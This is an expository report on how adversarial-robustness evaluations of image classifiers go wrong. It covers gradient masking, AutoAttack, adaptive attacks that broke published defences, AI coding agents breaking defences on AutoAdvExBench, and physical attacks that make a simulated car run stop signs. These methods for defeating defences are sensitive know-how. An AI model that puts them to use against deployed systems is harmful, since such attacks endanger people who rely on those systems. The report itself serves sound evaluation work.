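A developer who compares a classifier with and without adversarial training needs the robust accuracy of both versions, and the reliability of each figure depends on how well the attack finds errors. If the attack fails on an image, the classifier may be robust on that image, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that would cause an error.

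Let C be a network's clean accuracy and R its true robust accuracy, which a perfect attack would measure. The difference C − R is the share of test images that the network gets right at first but that some permitted change would spoil. If the attack succeeds on a fraction d of those images, the measured robust accuracy is

R + (1 − d)(C − R).

The robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, R. It equals R if the attack succeeds on every image that can be altered to cause an error, and is higher otherwise. For example, two testers could each report a robust accuracy of 54% for networks with a clean accuracy of 90%, even if R is 54% for the first network and zero for the second. This would happen if the first tester had a perfect attack and the second tester's attack succeeded on only 40% of the vulnerable images.

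To tell these cases apart, a tester needs evidence about the attack as well as the network. Running several attacks helps, because an image then counts as robust only if all of them fail. The share of images that pass this test is still an upper bound on the share that are truly robust.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Attacks often miss errors because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't lead to adversarial examples that exist. In contrast, the gradient does lead to one in a made-up classifier for single-pixel images. Let the score be s(x) = 0.5 − x, with the label "dark" if the score is positive and "light" otherwise. The seed image x = 0.425 has a score of 0.075, so it is "dark". The gradient of the score is −1 everywhere, so an attack raises x to lower the score. With a budget of ε = 0.1, it can raise x to 0.525, where the score is −0.025 and the label is "light".

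Now round the score down to the nearest hundredth:

q(x) = ⌊100 · s(x)⌋/100.

q is a step function, constant on intervals 0.01 wide. Its gradient is zero within each interval and doesn't exist at the edges. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so x stays at 0.425 and the attack finds no adversarial example. A random starting point helps only if it is already misclassified. But the rounding changes the label only for x between 0.49 and 0.5, so the image 0.525 is still an adversarial example.

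A tester can find it without gradients by comparing the scores at two points on either side of the seed:

(q(0.475) − q(0.375))/0.1 = (0.02 − 0.12)/0.1 = −1.

Comparing the rounded scores at two points recovers the slope of the original score if the points are far enough apart to span several steps. The points 0.424 and 0.426 are too close, because both have a rounded score of 0.07, which would suggest a slope of zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses very fine rounding as an example of why gradient-based attacks aren't always stronger than attacks that only query the model.

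Masking can also arise by accident. A network's last layer gives each class a score, and the network converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct class has a score of 5 and the only other class has a score of 3, the correct class has a probability p of 0.88. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, which is 0.12 here. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the label of every image unchanged, but 1 − p falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit precision. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

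### Nine defences, then thirteen

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%.

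The gradients failed for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Effect on the attack | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding | The gradient is zero, missing or wrong | Run the operation as usual, but use the derivative of a smooth substitute |
| Random choices made at each run | One gradient reflects only one set of choices | Average the gradient over many runs |
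| A very long chain of calculations | The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous | Rewrite the input in other variables so that the gradient avoids the chain |

An attacker can overcome rounding by treating its derivative as 1. In the one-pixel case, this restores the slope of −1 that PGD uses, and the attack succeeds. The same method works on defences that clean up an image before classifying it. Such a defence computes f(g(x)), where g removes suspicious detail and f is an ordinary classifier. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1 and use the gradient of f at g(x).

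The two remaining defences both used adversarial training, and neither masked its gradients. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its developers' claims.

After this, researchers tested new defences more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and defeated all of them. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so this result does not estimate how often defences fail. Athalye and colleagues' result of seven out of nine is closer to such an estimate, because they included every paper from one conference that met their criteria.

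The thirteen attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests reused an adaptive attack designed for another defence, without the changes needed for the new one. Three of the cases show what adapting an attack involves.

In a defence called k-winners-take-all, each layer of the network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest and make the output jump, so the gradient at a point is a poor guide to how the output changes nearby. The developers intended this effect, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies and used it to guide their attack. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.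 The unreliable gradients had probably spoiled the training too, because a network can't learn to resist adversarial examples that the training attack fails to find.

Another defence was designed to detect adversarial images by adding noise and measuring how much the class scores changed. Standard attacks tend to produce images that the network classifies with unusual confidence or that lie unusually close to a decision boundary, and the detector picked up both. Tramèr and colleagues chose an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to give the adversarial image almost the same scores as that image. The developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of these images. It caught none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

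The third case was a classifier that draws random numbers each time it runs. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same image, the classifier got it wrong 5–10% of the time, even if the image was unaltered. At a rate of 5%, someone who submits one image 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one error. The developers could lower the error rate by averaging over more random draws, but classification would take longer.

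### AutoAttack and what it changed

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill and time, and developers have little reason to try hard to break their own work. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, the ready-made set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The attacks differ enough that a defence that stops one often fails against another.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. This attack tries to raise the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the classifier's scores are very large.

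The second attack runs the same algorithm with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this loss is

−(z_y − z_other)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

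Of the other two attacks, FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did, instead of the highest loss within a budget. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

The table shows the accuracy left by each attack on four networks. The MNIST budget is 0.3, and the others are about 8/255.

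| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| CIFAR-10 defence with very large scores | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
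| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack on the network with very large scores would have concluded that the network was almost immune. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB caused no errors, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, was the most effective attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the developers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with much less computation.

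The re-evaluation also changed the ranking of the networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the three highest published robust accuracies from 68.7% to 36.45%, from 66.9% to 26.93%, and from 62.5% to 59.53%. The first two networks were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' much older one, so anyone who had built on them because of their published figures would have been misled.

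### Why a fixed set of attacks can still mislead

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. An adaptive attack can reduce accuracy much further. AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all defence with 18.50% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left it with 0.16%. The two groups cite slightly different claims for this defence, so they may have tested different versions, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference in accuracy.

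A fixed set of attacks also can't account for parts of a system that the set's designers didn't foresee, such as a detector that rejects suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they tested. Developers who know the attacks in advance may also keep adjusting a defence until it passes, without making it more robust to other attacks. *RobustBench* figures are therefore more useful for comparing networks of a familiar kind than for assessing a defence that works in a new way.

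AutoAttack's component attacks can also go wrong without the final robust accuracy showing it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes automatic checks for attacks that have gone wrong, and notes that it was still unclear how much combinations of attacks like AutoAttack suffer from these subtle failures.

### Checks on the strength of an attack

Several easy checks can reveal a weak attack. A tester can begin by increasing the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. The original tests of k-winners-take-all used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although Tramèr and colleagues say that restarts alone often lower accuracy by 10% or more. The step size also matters, because PGD with a badly chosen step size can stop making progress early, and running more steps then doesn't help.

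Next, the tester can increase the budget. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should keep falling. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, which is right for only about 10% of images when there are ten equally common classes. An attack that leaves accuracy well above that level has missed some errors. The developers of the classifier that draws random numbers had tested it on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, and their attacks hadn't reduced its accuracy to zero, which should have made them suspect the attacks.

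The tester should also compare attacks of different strength. An attack with many steps should find more errors than one with a single step, and an attack with full access to the model should find more than one that can only query it. If the weaker attack finds more, the stronger one has probably got stuck in its search. Some testers call this pattern "hardness inversion". Athalye and colleagues add a similar check with random changes. If any of 100,000 random changes within the budget causes an error, a gradient-based attack should have found one too.

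The comparison needs a good black-box attack, preferably one that queries the target directly. Transfer attacks are often too weak because the tester prepares them on a copy that may differ a great deal from the target. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

When an attack that doesn't use gradients beats a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack wasn't the best one available, and the tester should report the lower robust accuracy. This doesn't prove that the network's apparent robustness is false. Square Attack beat both versions of PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, but it lowered the robust accuracy only from 90.57% to 88.56%.

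These checks miss some problems. The noise-based detector showed no clear warning signs in its developers' results, partly because they reported little besides detection rates. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2019 guidelines include several of these checks, warn testers not to follow the list mindlessly. Croce and Hein found that authors who had tried to follow those guidelines could still overestimate robustness.

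### Planting an error to test the attack

A more direct approach is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify a network so that every image they test has an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. They keep all of the network except its last layer, so whatever blocked the attack in the original network should still be there. The procedure is as follows:

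1. Take a test image and make many random copies of it well inside the perturbation budget, plus at least one copy exactly at the limit.
2. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the inner copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
3. Run the attack under test on the modified network, starting from the original image. The copies at the limit are now adversarial examples, so a good attack should succeed.
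4. Repeat this for many images. The attack passes if it finds an error for at least 95% of them.

The one-pixel staircase would show that PGD can miss errors. A copy of the seed image at the limit, x = 0.525, has a rounded score of −0.03, while the seed has 0.07. A new last layer can separate the two, so an error exists. But the gradient is still zero, so PGD doesn't move and its success rate would be 0%.

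The planted error must not be too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random search with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If random search finds the error nearly as often, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is effective. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack's success rate with that of random search.

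Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had all been too weak, and it would have flagged eleven of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and the failed test led Zimmermann and colleagues to the faults in the other two.

In one evaluation, the original attack found the planted error only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the network being attacked kept changing. When the researchers fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error. The defence's robust accuracy then fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

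The developers of the other defence had tested it with an attack that ignored its detector. The test has two versions for defences with detectors. In one, the planted errors are ones the detector accepts. In the other, the attack must find planted errors that the detector rejects, which is hard for an attack that ignores the detector. The original attack succeeded 26% and 63% of the time on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account reduced the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

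The two weak evaluations that passed the test did so for different reasons. In one, the developers had set the attack to move each image away from the label the network gave it rather than from the correct label, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this, because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the planted errors were too easy to find, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

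Detecting eleven out of thirteen weak evaluations is a good rate, but it doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound one. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke the same defences also failed the test, even though they had drastically reduced robust accuracy. A failed test therefore means that a better attack probably exists, but the weaker attack's result may still be useful as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

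*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* looks for weak spots in a network by planting errors in its training data. The auditor picks 1% of the training images, choosing ones that seem easy to push across a decision boundary, and gives each the most plausible wrong label. After adversarial training, the auditor checks whether a small change to each mislabeled image makes the network switch to the correct label. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, this worked for 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on only 36.82% of the images the network classified correctly.

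Much of this difference comes from the method, since the auditor selects fragile images and then trains the network on labels that conflict with those of similar images. The 91.10% shows that a network with unremarkable average robustness can have regions with almost none, but it is not an estimate of how often ordinary images fail.

### Differences between implementations

Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of the software that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. All the attacks had the same limit on how often they could run the network or compute its gradient, so none could do better just by using more computation.

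AttackBench plots a network's accuracy against the budget for each attack. It then draws a single curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, and scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve. An attack that matches the curve everywhere scores 100%, but it may still miss errors, because the curve shows only the best results so far.

On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The causes included small differences in the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Two testers could therefore report using the same attack on the same network and get very different robust accuracies. A report should identify the library, its version and the settings as well as the attack.

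### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed individual attention. AI agents that read and write code have since begun to change this. The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of defences from research papers, along with 24 that experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images without exceeding the usual limit on the size of the changes. It breaks a defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

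The agents worked in four stages, much as a human expert would. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences the best agent in that first version got through each stage.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network correctly on an image | 31 |
| Compute gradients through the whole defence | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

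An agent's failure to break a defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. The agent failed on 20 defences before it began attacking them, mostly because the research code was complicated. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library.

The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. The best single model named, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defences. There seem to be no later published scores on this benchmark, but agents have become much better at programming since mid-2025. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Current agents would probably break well over 37% of the research defences,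 so a developer could reasonably test a new defence against an agent before publishing it.

### The best robust accuracies

*VanillaBench*, which covers models published up to 2024, lists a highest robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, for a very large network with 93.6% clean accuracy. Under the same four attacks, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 44.04%, the best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 study reached 59.53%, and the RobustBench leader in March 2021 reached 66.56%. Robust accuracy has improved slowly, and changes that are hard to see still make the 2024 leader misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

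This figure is more trustworthy than a first result for an unfamiliar defence, because adversarial training has withstood years of adaptive attacks, but it is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof can supply a lower bound. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, a verifier proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. There is no comparable proof for the CIFAR-10 leader.

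Zhang and colleagues, who misled commercial image models with altered photographs, note that adversarial training also becomes difficult to apply to larger models and that robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to others. They conclude that no current defence combines scale, guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

Rando and colleagues regard robustness to small changes as largely unsolved and say that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They point out that image classifiers are easier to evaluate than language models, because errors are clearly defined and the evaluator mainly needs to make sure that the gradient is smooth and leads to adversarial examples. Errors in language models usually have no such clear definition, and people still find attacks that automatic searches miss.

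## What passing an adversarial test leaves unshown

Even if a classifier passes against the strongest attack anyone could make, the result covers only the changes that the threat model permits, on seed images from one collection, with the classifier running by itself. A claim that the classifier is safe to use covers much more, and researchers have measured some of the failures that occur outside those limits.

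### Changes the test leaves out

A network trained against one norm usually keeps some robustness under others, but the amount varies widely. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) also reports the accuracy of networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

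| ImageNet network | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 (used in training) | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S, a small transformer | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, a larger transformer | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The ℓ∞ budget allows a much larger total change than the ℓ1 budget, but it limits the change to each pixel value. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, an attacker can turn 75 pixel values from black to white and leave the rest alone. The networks' training included no changes of this kind.

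The first two networks have almost the same robust accuracy under the norm they were trained on, but the transformer's accuracy under ℓ2 is more than twice as high. Small design choices can also affect accuracy differently under the two norms. Replacing the first layer of one small ConvNeXt raised its ℓ∞ accuracy only from 37.1% to 37.6%, but raised its ℓ2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2%. In another comparison, stronger data augmentation raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1%, a loss that a developer who measured only ℓ∞ accuracy would have missed.

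People barely notice rotations and shifts, but *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) rotated, scaled and shifted every CIFAR-10 test image and found that none of the altered images stayed within the norm budgets it considered. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about a tenth of the image's width and height on each image.

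| Network | Unaltered | One random combination | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

Adversarial training made the MNIST network worse at this task and hardly helped the CIFAR-10 one. The attack that works best on pixels also did badly here. After 200 gradient steps, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still 62.7% accurate, while picking the worst of ten random combinations reduced its accuracy to 20.1%. A tester who moves to a new kind of change therefore has to check the attack's strength again.

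Developers can train against rotations once they think of them. Training on the worst of ten random combinations raised the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy to 69.2%, and adding a majority vote over several rotated copies of each image raised it to 82%.

Robustness carries over somewhat better to patches, small areas an attacker can fill with any pattern. For *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), researchers designed ten square patches and pasted them onto photographs, covering about 5% of each. Three adversarially trained networks lost 13 to 15.5 percentage points of accuracy (one fell from 64.1% to 48.6%), while three ordinary networks lost 20 to 28. But this was a mild test, because the researchers had designed the patches to fool three other networks, none of them adversarially trained.

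*MultiRobustBench* (2023), the broadest comparison here, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. For each attack, it divided a network's accuracy by that of a small network trained against the same attack, then multiplied by 100. The best average score was 67.8. The best score on a network's worst attack was 3.3, so every network had at least one attack under which it classified at most 3.3% of images correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. Attacks that slightly warp the image were among the hardest to resist.

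Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks not used in training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against one type of change, such as bending, sometimes made a network less robust to others. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021), training against several norms at once nearly doubled the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack in an unfamiliar set, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. However, as *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) points out, developers can rarely anticipate which changes a system will meet, so any list of changes to train on will be incomplete.

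### When the right answer has changed

So far, this report has discussed classifiers that change their answer when they shouldn't. A classifier can also keep its answer when the input has changed enough to need a different one, and an ordinary robustness test counts this error as a success.

Passing an adversarial test can require a classifier to make errors. Suppose an image has one pixel, and its true class changes from "dark" to "light" at a pixel value of 0.5. If the seed image is 0.45 and the perturbation budget is 0.1, a classifier must call every image from 0.35 to 0.55 "dark" to pass, including those above 0.5, which are light. The test scores these wrong answers as correct because it compares every answer with the seed's label.

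Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such errors invariance adversarial examples. For a seed image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives the image a different true class. If the test's budget is larger than ε*, a classifier that passes misclassifies some image within that budget. If the budget is smaller, the test may leave out larger changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a shift by one pixel.

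A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

To see how much this matters in practice, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the nearest training digit of another class for each of 100 MNIST test digits, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved each test digit towards that match as far as the perturbation limits allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

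With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the automatic method changed the label that people gave to 37% of the digits, and the hand-made changes did so for 88%. The researchers then tested a network that had been proven to keep the correct test label for 87% of digits under any change of this size. On the automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%, and on the hand-made ones it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically sound, but it showed only that the network kept the original label, which people no longer gave to many of the changed digits.

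More robust networks generally did worse when changes to an image altered the label people gave it. On the 21 digits that people relabelled after automatic changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while a network trained against changes of that size never did. Even training against changes smaller than 0.1 left networks more vulnerable to these attacks than no defence.

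Ordinary test accuracy doesn't expose the problem because clues that don't define a class can still predict it well within a tidy dataset. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't remove that clue. A network that relies on it will be robust and accurate on MNIST digits, but its prediction won't change when someone redraws the digit.

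Budgets this large are unusual for photographs, so the effect there should be smaller, but it is already measurable at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 73.7% robust accuracy, then examined the 2,629 altered test images it misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four labellers could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" label, so the network was arguably right.

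Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score only about 90% on the full set of altered images, so a classifier with a perfect score would disagree with human judgement on some of them. These figures are rough because the panel was very small, with only three colleagues and a language model. The attacks also targeted a highly robust network, and earlier research had found that attacks on such networks are more likely to produce images that mislead people too.

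### Whether robust classifiers see as people do

Some research suggests that adversarial training makes networks more like human vision. For example, changes designed to alter a robust network's answer are more likely to alter a person's. But high robust accuracy does not by itself show that a classifier divides the world into classes roughly as people do.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images on which robust classifiers disagree. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships. The procedure was as follows:

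1. Choose two of the networks and give each a different target class, say "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Search through the inputs to an image generator for a picture that each network confidently assigns to its own target class.
3. Show the picture to ten people, who choose between the same two labels.

This produced 1,008 images, and each of 60 people judged 168 of them. The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual person's choice.

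| Prediction | Match with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images made to split them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.0% to 86.8% on images made to split each of the four |

The first row is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks. The two networks used to make an image always give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. If people agree with one network in a share h of cases, they agree with the other in 1 − h, and the two shares average one half whatever people choose. As expected, the four networks' figures average 50%.

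The design still allows each network's score to vary. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four networks, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The real results therefore show that none of the four is clearly closer to human judgement than the others, but they can't show how far the four as a group are from it.

The 17 other networks are better evidence on that question because nobody used them to make or select the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than people matched each other. With two labels, guessing would score 50%, so the networks got a little over halfway from guessing to the level of agreement between people. More robust networks didn't match people noticeably better, although with only 17 networks the study could have missed a moderate link.

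Even this comparison is hard for the networks, because a picture that two robust classifiers disagree about will probably divide others with similar training. The 17 networks matched one another only 67.2% of the time. The figures don't mean that robust classifiers disagree with people about a third of ordinary photographs. The study included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show that adversarial training makes the mismatch worse. In earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people mostly sided with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

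The study does show how little robust accuracy constrains a classifier away from the seed images. Adversarial training requires consistent answers only in a small region around each photograph. The generated pictures lay outside those regions, where a classifier can put the boundary between a lion and a race car almost anywhere without lowering its robust accuracy.

### What a thousand passes can show

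Even within its own threat model, a test covers only a sample of images. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 seed images at random, attacks each one, and finds no errors. If the attack succeeds on a share p of all the images in that source, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the attack would succeed on fewer than about 0.3% of images from that source. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of images closely approximates this limit, unless the sample is tiny.

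The bound on the failure rate applies only to the attack as the tester ran it, since a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed. It also applies only to images from the same source as the test images. For example, testing on a thousand ImageNet photographs doesn't bound the failure rate on pictures from a car's camera.

ImageNet classifiers are nowhere near passing on every image, so in practice the same reasoning gives a margin of error. Reznik and colleagues report robust accuracies measured on 1,000 random validation images. The best of their four networks scored 62.3%, and the 95% margin is

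1.96 · √(0.623 × 0.377 / 1000) ≈ 0.030,

or three points either way. The next network scored 60.1%. Since both faced the same images, the comparison depends on how many images only one of them got right. The gap of 22 images is larger than chance would usually produce if there were fewer than about 125 such images. A gap of four images, which separates the 60.1% network from another on their list, is too small to rank anything.

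All of this depends on random selection. Suppose that 90% of the pictures a system receives are well lit and 10% are dim, and that an attack succeeds on 0.1% of the well-lit ones and 20% of the dim ones. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%.

A random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain failures, about 21 on average. But a tester who chose 1,000 clear, well-lit pictures, perhaps just because they looked like good examples, would have a 37% chance of finding none. If that happened, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, when the true rate is seven times as high.

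Near-duplicate images cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A thousand frames from 20 videos may behave more like 20 independent images, in which case finding no failures gives an upper limit of about 14% on the failure rate. Attacking one image 1,000 times searches it more thoroughly, but it still counts as one seed image.

Repeated testing can also invalidate the bound. If 20 versions of a classifier each have a failure rate of 0.3%, each has a 5% chance of passing on a fresh random sample. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, so a developer who reports only a passing version gives little evidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%.

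### From a wrong label to an accident

A classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and the rest of the system can correct its errors or make them worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied this effect for stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from a range of distances, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign. They then drove a simulated car whose camera missed the sign at those rates.

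The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of cases, averaged over distance, yet the car never ran a stop sign. Its software tracks each sign from frame to frame and drops a sign only after missing it many times in a row. If a detector misses a sign in a fraction m of frames and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses the sign in 40 consecutive frames is m⁴⁰.

| Frames missed | Chance of missing 40 in a row |
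|---|---|
| 60% | About 1 in 750 million |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 45% |

The distance at which the detector misses the sign also matters. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the attack would not have made the car lose track of the sign before braking.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where failing to detect the sign would matter. For one detector at 35 miles per hour, the average attack success rose only from 41% to 62%, but the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose from 0% to 100%. A T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, even without a redesign.

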